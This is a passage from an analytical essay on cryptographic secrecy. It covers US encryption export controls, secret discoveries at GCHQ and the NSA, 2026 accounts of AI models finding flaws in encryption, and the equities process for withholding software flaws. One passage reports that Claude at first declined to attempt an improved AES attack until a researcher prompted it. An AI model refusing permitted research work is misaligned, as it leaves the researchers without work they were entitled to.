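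The unclassified part of the study contained evidence for both sides. The NSA confirmed that there were "a significant number" of foreign products made specifically for security, mostly from Western Europe. But all the general-purpose programs with encryption that the Commerce Department found, such as word processors and databases, were American. Sources in 14 of the 31 countries said that the controls limited American companies' market share, while sources in seven saw little or no effect. The department also sent questionnaires to 206 software companies and other interested parties, and received 36 completed surveys from makers of encryption software. Only one company could give specific examples of losing a sale to a foreign competitor because a licence was refused.

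That last result understates the losses, because many companies had stopped applying for licences and many small ones sold only in the United States. Walker cited Semaphore, an American company that wanted to bid with AT&T to protect the Hong Kong immigration department's network. Semaphore asked for a ruling before bidding and learned that it could not export the equipment. According to Semaphore, its competitors all offered products from the British firm Racal, which faced no such restriction. A survey of refused licences might miss a lost sale like this because the company withdrew before formally applying.

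Industry's estimates had the opposite weakness. The Economic Strategy Institute predicted in 1998 that the controls would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $96 billion by 2002. The forecast included slower growth in other industries and savings that companies would miss, so it depended heavily on assumptions about how the internet would develop.

### Whether unfriendly buyers could get them

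TIS also tried to show that foreign companies exported freely. Everything it ordered reached the United States within a few days, and Walker concluded that America's allies had much looser controls. But TIS was an American company ordering from friendly countries. The Commerce and NSA study suggested that these governments might treat exports to the United States more liberally because of close relations, or because DES was an American standard. The fast deliveries to Maryland were therefore weak evidence of what would happen to an order from Iran or Libya.

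Other cases are better evidence that foreign buyers could get strong encryption despite the American controls. Several foreign companies advertised their freedom to export. For example, Cybernetica, an Estonian firm, told customers that Estonian law let it sell strong encryption to almost any country. American rules also allowed exporters to send printed computer code abroad but not the same code on a disk. In 1998 the American company Network Associates arranged for a Swiss company to write its own version of the encryption program PGP from specifications in a book.

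Netscape's browser shows how quickly foreign programmers could add strong encryption once they had the rest of a product. On March 31, 1998, Netscape published the browser's source code with the encryption removed, so the export rules did not apply. According to Wolfe, a group of developers in Australia and Britain had a version with strong encryption ready 15 hours later. The algorithms were already public and the group had plenty of skilled programmers, so it only had to put the parts together.

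The controls also created some of the foreign availability that critics cited against them. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, sold banks software that added 128-bit encryption to the weak export versions of American browsers. An advisory committee quoted by Hoffman and colleagues said Brokat had half of the European internet banking market by 1998. An official can be right that foreigners lack a product, but restricting exports on that basis can lead foreign companies to develop it.

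### The Commerce Department's yearly justifications

The Export Administration Act required the Commerce Department to explain regularly why it was keeping its foreign policy controls. The relevant chapters come from the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption* (March 1998), *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) and *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001).

| Report | What the bureau said about foreign capability | What it concluded about the controls |
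|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Claims of widespread foreign availability were "inaccurate", and American encryption was on the whole superior | They achieved their purpose |
| 2000 | The number of countries able to make highly sophisticated products was "small", and these were generally friendly | They "can be very effective" and achieved their purpose |
| 2001 | The number was "growing", but mostly among friendly countries | They "can be very effective" and achieved their purpose |

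In 1998 the bureau attributed its finding to the joint study with the NSA. This is hard to reconcile with the study's public summary, in which the NSA confirmed that a significant number of foreign products existed. The secret pages may have supported the stronger claim, for example by showing that most of the products were easy to break. But that would be a finding about quality, and the bureau presented its finding as one about availability, then discussed quality separately.

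The statements of 2000 and 2001 are easier to reconcile with the surveys. Hoffman and colleagues counted every country with at least one product, however simple, while the bureau referred only to "highly sophisticated" encryption. It did not say which countries qualified or how it decided. Most of the 35 countries in the 1999 survey were on good terms with Washington, as the bureau said, but the list also included Russia and Iran. Production in friendly countries keeps encryption from unfriendly buyers only if those countries also control their exports. In December 1998, the United States and its partners in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 33 countries on exports with military uses, agreed to control mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits, but each government still issued its own licences.

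The bureau's conclusion hardly depended on foreign capability. All three reports defined the purpose of the controls as stopping American exports that would be contrary to American interests. A control can achieve that even if the buyer gets the same product from Germany. The bureau gave a different reason each time the facts changed, which suggests that it started from the policy and looked for support. But the rules it defended in 2001 were much looser than those of 1998, and looser rules need less justification.

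### Availability and use

The National Research Council's committee agreed with critics of the export controls that there were many foreign suppliers of encryption and that hundreds of thousands of people probably had the skill to download it from the internet. Major powers also made their own, and some foreign targets already used encryption that was unbreakable in practice. But the committee also agreed with supporters of the controls that none of this had led to wide use. Most people would not install a separate program to encrypt their files and used what came with their ordinary software. Over half of the world's information technology sales came from the United States, and few foreign companies offered similar software with encryption built in.

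The committee's example of Netscape supports this. Customers in the United States could legally buy a boxed version of the browser with 128-bit encryption, but Netscape limited the version it offered on the internet to 40 bits because foreigners could download it. Far more Americans used the weaker version because it was easier to get. If Americans did not take the trouble to get strong encryption when they legally could, many foreign users probably did not either.

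Export controls were not the only reason few people used encryption. The committee noted that use was low even in the United States, where no law prevented it. The Commerce and NSA study estimated that encryption software made up only 1% to 3% of the software market. Many customers did not think about security at all, and removing the controls in 1992 would not have changed that immediately.

Wolfe objected that terrorists and drug dealers had every reason to look for the strongest encryption they could find. This is a good argument against relying on export controls to keep encryption from careful criminals, but a weaker one against the NSA's case, because an agency that collects communications in bulk also learns from people who are careless or do not know that anyone is listening.

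### The liberalisation of January 2000

On January 14, 2000, the Commerce Department published rules that let companies export encryption of any key length to almost any non-government customer after a technical review. Foreign governments could also buy "retail" products, meaning those on general sale that customers could not easily modify. The rules still excluded countries under American embargo. In October, the department let companies ship most products to the European Union and eight other countries as soon as they notified it.

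The department described the changes as a response to developments in the international market, but it never formally found that foreign products were comparable. The 2001 report still quoted the paragraph of Executive Order 13026 that set that test aside. Pressure from Congress probably mattered as well. A House bill to relax the controls had 257 co-sponsors, a majority of the chamber, though committees had produced conflicting versions of it. The National Research Council's committee had identified two purposes for the controls, delaying the spread of strong encryption and letting officials see how new products worked. The new rules largely gave up the first but kept the second, which the government valued, through the technical review.

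The controls probably delayed strong encryption in ordinary American software sold abroad. Microsoft shipped a version of Windows worldwide with a 40-bit module as its default, and some makers of general-purpose software told the Commerce Department that the rules had affected their plans to add security features. The delay could have lasted until 2000 for a product that would otherwise have had strong encryption from the start, but it was probably shorter for most products, because there was little demand for encryption before internet commerce grew in the mid-1990s. Governments and others willing to install a separate program could get strong encryption throughout the period, so the controls delayed them little or not at all.

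The delay also left legitimate users exposed. The committee heard that intruders had broken into a multinational company's customer support office in China and apparently copied computer files. Encryption would have limited the damage, but the export rules had made it hard to install because a Chinese company owned the site.

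## Cryptographic discoveries kept secret, 1970 to 2026

Cryptographers at intelligence agencies do not publish their work, and they sometimes find an idea years before anyone outside. In three cases, enough detail is now public to compare the dates of the secret and open work. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI faced a similar choice between secrecy and publication when their AI models found weaknesses in encryption.

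### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key, often by courier. In January 1970 James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in an internal report that sharing a key beforehand was unnecessary in principle. The recipient could give everyone a key for locking messages and keep a different key for unlocking them. Ellis had no practical way to do this, but Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined the agency, found one in November 1973. It relies on multiplying two large prime numbers being easy and recovering them from the product being very hard. Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, reported another method in January 1974. In August 1976 he described one that needed less computation and lets two people agree on a secret key over a line that others can hear.

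Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the general idea and a method like Williamson's in November 1976. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced RSA, which is nearly the same as Cocks's method. Diffie and Hellman also went beyond the GCHQ papers in one important way by proposing digital signatures, which let anyone check who sent a message.

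GCHQ did not reveal that it had discovered public-key cryptography first until December 1997, a month after its cryptographer James Ellis died. It seems to have made little use of the idea while it was secret, partly because the arithmetic was slow on the computers of the time. Outside researchers had published the same methods by the end of 1977, so after that GCHQ's secrecy concealed only how early it had found them.

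### Differential cryptanalysis

IBM designed the DES cipher in the early 1970s, with advice from the NSA. Its designers knew of an attack now called differential cryptanalysis. An attacker has the cipher encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then compares the results. If some differences in the output turn up more often than they would by chance, they reveal information about the key. By 1974 the IBM team had chosen the substitution tables inside DES to resist this attack, and after talks with the NSA the team kept its reasons secret.

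Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis in 1990. They found that DES resisted it surprisingly well and that many small changes to the cipher's tables would have made it much weaker. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained that they had known of the technique and had strengthened DES against it. The NSA had feared that describing the design would reveal a technique that worked against many ciphers, and that the United States would lose part of its lead in cryptography.

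DES therefore protected its users against an attack they didn't know about, but other designers didn't know to defend against it. Biham and Shamir broke several ciphers, including FEAL, which Japanese engineers had published in 1987. The NSA may have seen this as a benefit, since messages in weak foreign ciphers are easier to read. But the secrecy also created distrust at home, where critics who could get no explanation of the DES tables suspected for years that the NSA had hidden a weakness in them.

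### Soliloquy

GCHQ researchers devised an encryption scheme called Soliloquy in 2007. They hoped it would resist quantum computers, since a large enough one could break RSA. The scheme used a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions on which some problems are very hard to solve. Between 2010 and 2013 they found that a quantum computer could break Soliloquy too, and they abandoned it. They described the attack at a workshop in October 2014.

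Earlier that year, four academics had published a quantum algorithm that did most of what GCHQ's attack did. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein (2022) accused GCHQ of suppressing the attack until outsiders had everything except one observation about the lattice. He conceded that they could easily have missed that observation for years, and noted that GCHQ never explained what led it to publish. The timing fits his accusation but would also fit a slow internal review, and in either case the secret had already lost much of its value by the time GCHQ published.

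### How long the secrets lasted

| Discovery | Secret work | Open work | Lead | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | Almost 7 years | December 1997 |
| Encryption based on prime factors | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, August 1977 | Almost 4 years | December 1997 |
| Key agreement over an open line | Williamson, January 1974 to August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months to almost 3 years | December 1997 |
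| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974; NSA, date unknown | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | At least 16 years | 1994 |
| Quantum attack on Soliloquy | GCHQ, 2010 to 2013 | Academics (main step) and GCHQ, 2014 | 1 to 4 years | October 2014 |

In 1970 the Defense Science Board guessed that a secret was unlikely to last five years, which was right for three of these five discoveries but badly wrong for differential cryptanalysis. The table probably understates how long such secrets last, because an agency has little reason to admit a discovery that nobody else has made. But it measures the lead over people who publish. Soviet codebreakers did not, so the lead over them, the rival that mattered most, may have been shorter or may never have existed.

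The leads also depended on how many people were looking. In 1970 hardly anyone outside governments worked on cryptography, but by 2014 it was a large academic field. AI models have since made it possible for people without years of training to search for weaknesses.

### The attack on HAWK

HAWK was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the American standards agency, for signature schemes that would resist quantum computers. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years when Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a symmetry in its lattice that made its keys easier to recover. The work took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), and the person directing the model was not an expert on lattices. The number of steps needed to recover a key for the smallest version fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸,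 a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the flaw in June and published the attack method on July 28. Wetmore (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* that the designers withdrew the scheme. Nobody was using HAWK, so a rival could not have used the attack to read or forge anything. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at cryptanalysis, because so many new schemes were still under consideration.

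Anthropic's attack on HAWK would not have stayed secret for long. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that by the day Anthropic published, a separate team had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK by a different mathematical route. Anthropic's lead was probably a few months at most, while GCHQ's leads had lasted years.

In the same post, Anthropic said researchers should consider how to respond if a model found an attack with an immediate effect on systems in use, and that governments, universities and industry would all have to help answer that question.

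### The lattice results

On November 30 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography. The main one describes a quantum attack on certain problems about structured lattices, whose regular patterns allow smaller keys but may also help an attacker. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two American standards for resisting quantum computers, use such lattices. Both are meant for general use, unlike HAWK.

Anthropic had sent drafts on November 16 to the US government and several outside cryptographers from the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the panel concluded that the attack did not threaten the standards. Even against their smallest versions, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, and older attacks are much faster. The result matters because enlarging the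 structured parts of these systems would increase security against quantum attack much more slowly than experts had believed. The panel expected others to improve the attack soon, but could not tell whether the improvements would ever threaten a working system.

Publication probably gave rivals a useful starting point, but it gave the same one to everyone who defends these systems, while organisations were still choosing which ones to adopt. It also ended some of the speculation. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that rumours of a broken internet had spread over the preceding weekend, after The Guardian wrote that AI companies were holding back important findings.

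### The findings that the companies withheld

Two days later the NSA and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA separately urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The two messages are compatible because replacing encryption takes years, so organisations have to start long before the danger arrives. Kobie (2026), in *Confused by warnings?*, interpreted them as a disagreement between the agencies.

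The agencies did not identify the companies or the algorithms (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). On December 3 Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to the lattice papers. He had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it and thought it would remain a matter for national security (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). His estimate of which rivals could use the discovery excluded only the weaker ones.

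On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had "separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses were in the mathematics itself and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

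It is unclear how serious the weaknesses are. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that neither the companies nor the government had said whether the findings break a system or only weaken the assumptions behind it. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. If so, the companies themselves did not yet have a working attack.

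### Why they published one set and withheld the other

| | HAWK | Lattice papers | Undisclosed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use? | No | Yes, in new standards | Yes |
| Practical attack? | Only on the smallest version | No | Not disclosed |
| Warning before publication | To the designers, in June | To outside experts and the government, 14 days | To the government, length not disclosed |
| Remedy | Withdraw the scheme | None needed yet | Replace the systems, over several years |
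| What the public got | The full method | The full method | The existence of the weaknesses |

Anthropic could publish the lattice papers and the attack on HAWK without knowing whether a rival already had the results, because they gave a rival nothing to attack. The harm per year from disclosure was therefore close to zero. The undisclosed weaknesses affect systems that people rely on, so it matters a great deal who else has found them.

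The companies and the government could keep silent about these weaknesses, warn people without giving the method, or publish everything. The American government's deadlines for replacing old encryption run to 2030 for its most important systems and 2035 for the rest. For illustration, suppose users would take eight years to replace the old encryption without a warning and four with one, and that a rival with the method does 100 units of harm a year until they finish. Suppose also that no rival has the method yet, and that publishing it would not make users switch faster than a warning.

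| Time rivals need without help | Silence | Warning only | Full publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 775 | 375 | 400 |
| 2 years | 600 | 200 | 400 |
| 16 years, or 3 years after a warning | 0 | 100 | 400 |

If rivals are three months behind, the warning prevents a lot of harm, and withholding the method adds little. If they are as far behind as the open world was on differential cryptanalysis, silence is best, because a warning would only help them. Warning people while withholding the method makes most sense when the lead is a year or two. It is also reasonable when the lead is unknown, since it is never the worst option in the table.

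Full publication could change these figures, because it might persuade reluctant organisations to move to new encryption faster and would let outsiders check the findings. However, *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. New encryption cannot protect those messages, and publishing the method would expose them. This is a strong reason to withhold the method, and it does not apply to most software flaws.

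### What two separate discoveries imply

If two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, a third laboratory may well find some too. But the companies did not say they had found the same weaknesses, and some reports obscured this. Johnson, for example, wrote that both had discovered "the flaws", which suggests a single set.

The difference affects any estimate of what a rival has. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then checking how many fish in a second catch are marked. The same arithmetic works for weaknesses. If each company found five and four were the same, the estimated total is 5 × 5 ÷ 4, or about six, and a capable rival would probably find the same ones. If only one was the same, the estimate is 25. A rival would then be less likely to know any particular weakness but would probably have found others, and repairing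 the known ones would leave many others in place.

The two searches were also not fully independent. Both companies train their models on much of the same published mathematics, and both would test the most widely used systems first. A Chinese laboratory would do the same, so the overlap would still be evidence of what it would find. An intelligence agency with decades of secret research might look elsewhere.

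Only the companies and the government know how much the findings overlap. The companies also withheld the exact dates, which would have been the best public evidence of how long their secret might last. The dates would show how soon one company followed the other and how long each search took. A rival could also use them to judge how much effort to put in.

### What the warning told rivals

Readers of the announcements learned that AI models had found weaknesses in the mathematics rather than in faulty software. The companies added that the post-quantum standards rely on different mathematics, so the affected systems are probably among those that these standards are meant to replace, chiefly RSA and elliptic-curve encryption. In its guidance, the NSA told operators to remove several methods that it had never approved for secret networks, but did not say that anyone had weakened them.

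Suppose a rival had 20 systems to examine, one of them weak, and spent a month on each. It would find the weak one after 10.5 months on average, or 2.5 months if the announcements cut the list to four. A well-informed rival would save less time because it would have started with RSA anyway.

Knowing that a weakness exists may help more than a shorter list, as the Corson panel argued about technology in general. Anthropic's work on AES, a very widely used cipher, suggests that this also applies to AI. The company wanted Claude to improve the best attack on a weakened form of the cipher. At first Claude would not try, because it considered an improvement impossible. It made progress after a researcher wrote that models tend not to try such problems and need prompting. The attack it found was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, though still far from practical and no threat to the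 full cipher. A rival who knows that AI has found weaknesses in working systems has good reason to keep prompting.

The existence of the discoveries might not have stayed secret for long even without disclosure. According to VandeHei, the companies and the government had been discussing them privately since the summer. The Financial Times reported that AI companies were behind the warning, and the companies confirmed it two days later (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). At least three companies, several American agencies and an ally knew something by then.

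Partial disclosure also caused harm. People guessed at what had been withheld, and some guessed that banks would be vulnerable within days or weeks. Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, lost more than 20% of its value. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the statements of December 5 as an attempt to calm people after a week of mixed messages.

CIRG had asked AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. This would help people choose safe systems, but it conflicts with keeping successful attacks secret. If a company lists every system that resisted attack, readers will notice which widely used systems are missing.

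### The dispute over further research

In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to the speed of progress in AI and added that "American labs are not the only research labs". They gave no evidence that anyone abroad had found the weaknesses. The remark supports their call to replace old encryption quickly, which is the right response if rivals are close behind. It also supports their case against limits on their own research. American software companies argued similarly in the 1990s, when they cited foreign products to oppose export controls.

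Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within national borders or a few laboratories. She accepts the need for caution in disclosing attacks on systems in use, but distinguishes this from slowing discovery itself. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

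Her argument is persuasive that rivals will find such weaknesses, but less persuasive about when they will. Biham and Shamir found differential cryptanalysis 16 years after IBM did. American research can also shorten a rival's search if the rival steals the results, and VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might do this. If American laboratories stopped looking for weaknesses, they would have no new discoveries to leak, but defenders would not know which systems to replace first.

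Fearing theft, the government had already asked the companies to pause this research, but VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. On December 6 Reuters reported that the NSA was considering also requiring security clearances for the researchers and a first look at any codebreaking discovery. Wheatley (2026) relays that report in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* and says that Anthropic paused in October and Google and OpenAI in November. Wheatley also dates the order to stop to the week of the public warning, so the sequence is unclear. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that by December 7 industry and independent experts were arguing that controls would harm national security.

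Wheatley also cites some experts' estimate that the best Chinese models are about 90 days behind the American ones. A two-month pause would use up most of that lead if Chinese laboratories kept working on the same problems. But the estimate is for models in general, and a laboratory with an equally good model might not have looked for these weaknesses, or might lack the computing power to turn them into an attack.

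If 90 days is roughly right, secrecy would protect only a small part of the transition. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to replace their own systems by the middle of 2027. Britain wants organisations to have moved their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, four years after the warning. Ninety days is about a sixteenth of that time.

The companies and the NSA both have interests in the answer. Clearance rules could exclude many of the companies' foreign researchers, even from work they had done themselves, so the companies benefit if people believe that rivals will soon catch up. The NSA protects American communications but also reads foreign ones, and an unpublished weakness could help it read them until its targets change their encryption. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that outsiders never know which role is driving the agency's decisions. The NSA issued a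 public warning sooner than the companies had expected, which is hard to explain if it mainly wanted to keep exploiting the weaknesses. It urged the operators and suppliers of the most sensitive American networks to upgrade, but foreign targets could read this advice too. The agency could still gain from targets that are slow to upgrade, and a right to see new discoveries first would give it that advantage more often.

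## Software flaws that governments keep secret

Intelligence agencies also keep ordinary programming mistakes secret. A program might fail to check what kind of file it is opening, which lets an attacker send it harmful code in place of a picture. Such a flaw is called a zero-day until the software's maker releases a repair. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to break into a computer. An agency with a zero-day in Windows can use it against foreign computers, but the same flaw leaves hospitals and government offices at home open to attack if they run Windows. Whether the agency should tell Microsoft depends largely on whether someone else has found the flaw or soon will. Researchers can count how often two people find the same flaw because software has so many of them, which nobody could do for bomb designs.

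### How the equities process works

The United States has had a government-wide equities process since 2010, but for years officials said little about it. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing secret NSA hacking tools. The White House released the rules on November 15, 2017, after technology experts and others demanded more openness, according to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017). The Washington Times (2017) called the release the government's first public explanation of the process, although President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, Michael Daniel, had listed some of the questions officials ask in a 2014 blog post.

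The U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) gives ten departments and agencies a seat on an Equities Review Board. They are the White House budget office, the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of Defense (including the NSA), Justice (including the FBI), Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Commerce and Energy. A flaw goes through these steps:

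1. An agency that learns of a new flaw sends a description to a secretariat at the NSA, with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day, and those with an interest have five business days to agree or object.
3. If they disagree, they have seven business days to negotiate before the case goes to the board.
4. The board tries to reach consensus and otherwise votes. An agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.
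5. If the decision is to disclose, the government tells the maker, normally within seven business days. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board looks at it again each year.

The board weighs defence against the flaw's value for spying, policing and military operations, and also considers relations with companies and allies. Under defence, the charter lists questions about how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, whether users would install a fix, and how likely hostile actors are to discover the flaw or otherwise learn of it. The charter gives no threshold for that likelihood and no method for estimating it.

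The charter favours disclosure unless there is "a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. This presumption is the reverse of the Defense Department's 1966 rule, under which classifiers who lacked evidence assumed that foreigners did not already have the information. However, the charter exempts flaws that the government has promised a supplier or a foreign partner to keep secret. In 2016 the FBI paid for a way into a dead gunman's iPhone without buying the technical details, so it had nothing to submit for review.

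Rob Joyce, the White House official who released the charter, had earlier run the NSA's hacking division. In a blog post quoted in the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017), he argued that the government needed some flaws to use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked".

### Where "nobody but us" came from

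Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, explained the agency's jargon term NOBUS ("nobody but us") to The Washington Post in 2013. His example was a weakness in encryption that an attacker could exploit only with "four acres of Cray computers in the basement". If nobody else had such computers, he thought, the NSA had no legal or ethical duty to get the weakness repaired. His test was whether others could exploit a weakness, even if they already knew about it.

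An ordinary software flaw seldom has a barrier like that. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, found that developers typically needed 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit in the collection it examined. A rival that finds such a flaw can soon use it, so "nobody but us" has to mean that nobody else will find it, which is a claim about the rediscovery rate.

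### RAND's collection of exploits

Ablon and Bogart examined records from 2002 to 2016 of 207 exploits from a private group of developers, which they called BUSBY. They checked whether anyone outside the group had since made each underlying flaw public, then calculated the share of the stock that outsiders had found in a given interval. The median was 5.76% for one-year intervals and 0.87% for 90-day intervals. For a single interval covering all 14 years, the share was 40%.

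Ablon and Bogart estimated how long an exploit lasts before an outsider discloses the flaw. The average was 6.9 years, but a quarter of exploits lasted no more than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. They looked for features that might predict a long life, such as the type of flaw or whether the software's code was public, and found none that were statistically significant. An equities board that tries to pick out the flaws nobody else will find therefore has little evidence to guide it, although the sample may have been too small to reveal a pattern.

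The yearly rate and the lifespans are hard to reconcile. At 5.7% a year, outsiders would find about 26% of flaws within 5.07 years, but RAND estimated that half the exploits were dead by then. An average life of 6.9 years with constant risk implies a loss of about 13.5% a year. Part of the gap probably comes from the sample. Ablon and Bogart based the lifespans on only 127 exploits, leaving out those that programmers had unknowingly disabled while revising code, those in abandoned products and those whose status was uncertain. As far as anyone knew, outsiders had not found any of these, so omitting them shortens the estimated lifespans. The yearly figure is also a median, so a few years with unusually many discoveries hardly affect it.

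### Duplicate reports to software makers

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used software makers' records, which list two finders when a second person reports a flaw before the maker announces it. In July 2017 they reported that 15% to 20% of more than 4,300 flaws had at least two independent finders within a year. They combined this with another researcher's estimate of the NSA's stock of secret flaws and suggested that rediscovery of those flaws might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year.

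After criticism from other researchers, Herr and colleagues rechecked the data and found a mistake. They had relied on the "duplicate" labels in the database for Google's Chrome browser, but many of those duplicates came from Google's automatic testing system reporting the same flaw more than once, and others came from one person reporting a flaw twice. They then went through the Chrome duplicates by hand and kept only those with two different finders, counting a Google test and an outside researcher as two.

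The revised version, published that October, covered 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity. The overall rate fell to 12.7%. It was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for the Firefox browser and 21.9% for Google's Android phone system. Herr and colleagues also withdrew the calculation about the NSA because no public research had shown how the flaws that governments keep secret differ from others.

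In the fourth source, the encryption library OpenSSL, only two of 57 flaws were duplicates, a rate of 3.5%. This is probably too low, because the project's records can miss duplicates. Two teams found OpenSSL's most famous flaw, Heartbleed, within days of each other in 2014, but the records credit only one of them.

### Why the two rates are not comparable

| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues, revised |
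|---|---|---|
| Sample | 207 exploits from one private group | 2,679 flaws reported to four software projects |
| Period | 2002 to 2016 | 2009 to 2017 |
| What counts as rediscovery | An outsider makes the flaw public | A different person reports the same flaw to the maker |
| Time for a second finder to appear | Years, for as long as the flaw stays secret | From the first report until public notice, often weeks |
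| Result | 5.76% in a typical year | 12.7% in total |

Herr and colleagues describe their figures as yearly rates, but most of the flaws were open to rediscovery for less than a year, because people have little reason to report a flaw again once the software's maker announces a repair. Someone connected with OpenSSL told them that the announcement could come in as little as seven days. If the makers had left the flaws unrepaired, as an agency does with the ones it keeps secret, more people would probably have found them.

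However, flaws that people report to software makers are probably easier to find than those in a professional exploit collection. Many reporters use the same testing tools, and one researcher's success can lead others to search the same part of a program. In data from Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward schemes for reporting flaws, the duplicate rate was 16.9% in the most serious category and 28.1% in the next, which suggests that easier, less serious flaws attract more duplicate reports.

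RAND's sample is closer to what an agency would keep, so its rate is the better starting point for an equities decision. It probably still underestimates *q*, the chance that a rival has the flaw. Ablon and Bogart could detect a second finder only if the flaw became public. A foreign agency that found the flaw would keep it secret, so they could not measure how often that happened.

### One flaw and a stock of fifty

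Suppose outsiders find 5.7% of an agency's flaws each year, and each discovery is independent of the others. The chance that someone finds a particular flaw within *t* years is

1 − (1 − 0.057)ᵗ

If outsiders have a 5.7% chance of finding a given flaw each year, they have a 33% chance of finding it over the average flaw's life, which RAND puts at 6.9 years. For a stock of *n* flaws, the chance that outsiders find at least one within a year is 1 − 0.943ⁿ. With 50 flaws it is 95%, and the agency should expect outsiders to find about three a year.

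If each flaw had a 12.7% chance of becoming known to others in a given year, the chance of this happening to a single flaw within 6.9 years would be 61%, and an agency with a stock of 50 would lose six or seven a year. The agency could be right that each flaw will probably stay secret this year, but it would almost certainly be wrong to expect all of them to. An equities board that considers one flaw at a time may never notice this.

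Discoveries are unlikely to be fully independent. If the 50 flaws were split evenly among five products, and anyone who found one flaw in a product also found the other nine, the chance of losing any in a given year would fall to 25%. But in a year when the agency lost any, it would lose at least ten, and its average yearly loss would still be about three.

In the first section's example of a flaw in shared software, disclosure was the better choice once *q* passed 0.25. If every rediscovery were hostile, *q* for a flaw that nobody else knew at the start would reach 0.25 after almost five years at RAND's rate, and after about two years at 12.7%. In practice, many people who find a flaw report it to the software's maker, which ends the agency's access but protects the public.

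### How many flaws the government discloses

In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that had passed through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. It added that makers had fixed some of the rest before it could tell them. The percentage doesn't show how serious the undisclosed flaws were, or how long the NSA used the disclosed ones before reporting them.

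According to the first public annual report on the equities process, the government disclosed 39 software flaws in 2023, including ten it had decided in earlier years to keep secret. The yearly reviews therefore change some decisions. But the report did not give the number of flaws the government still held, so nobody outside the government can calculate the share it disclosed.

If the NSA's percentage applied to the whole government in 2023, the government would have kept about four flaws secret for the 39 it disclosed. If it kept four every year and each lasted 6.9 years, the stock would settle at roughly 27. Jason Healey of Columbia University estimated in 2016 that the government held dozens. Even with 27 flaws, the chance that someone else finds at least one in a given year is about 80% at RAND's rediscovery rate.

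### EternalBlue

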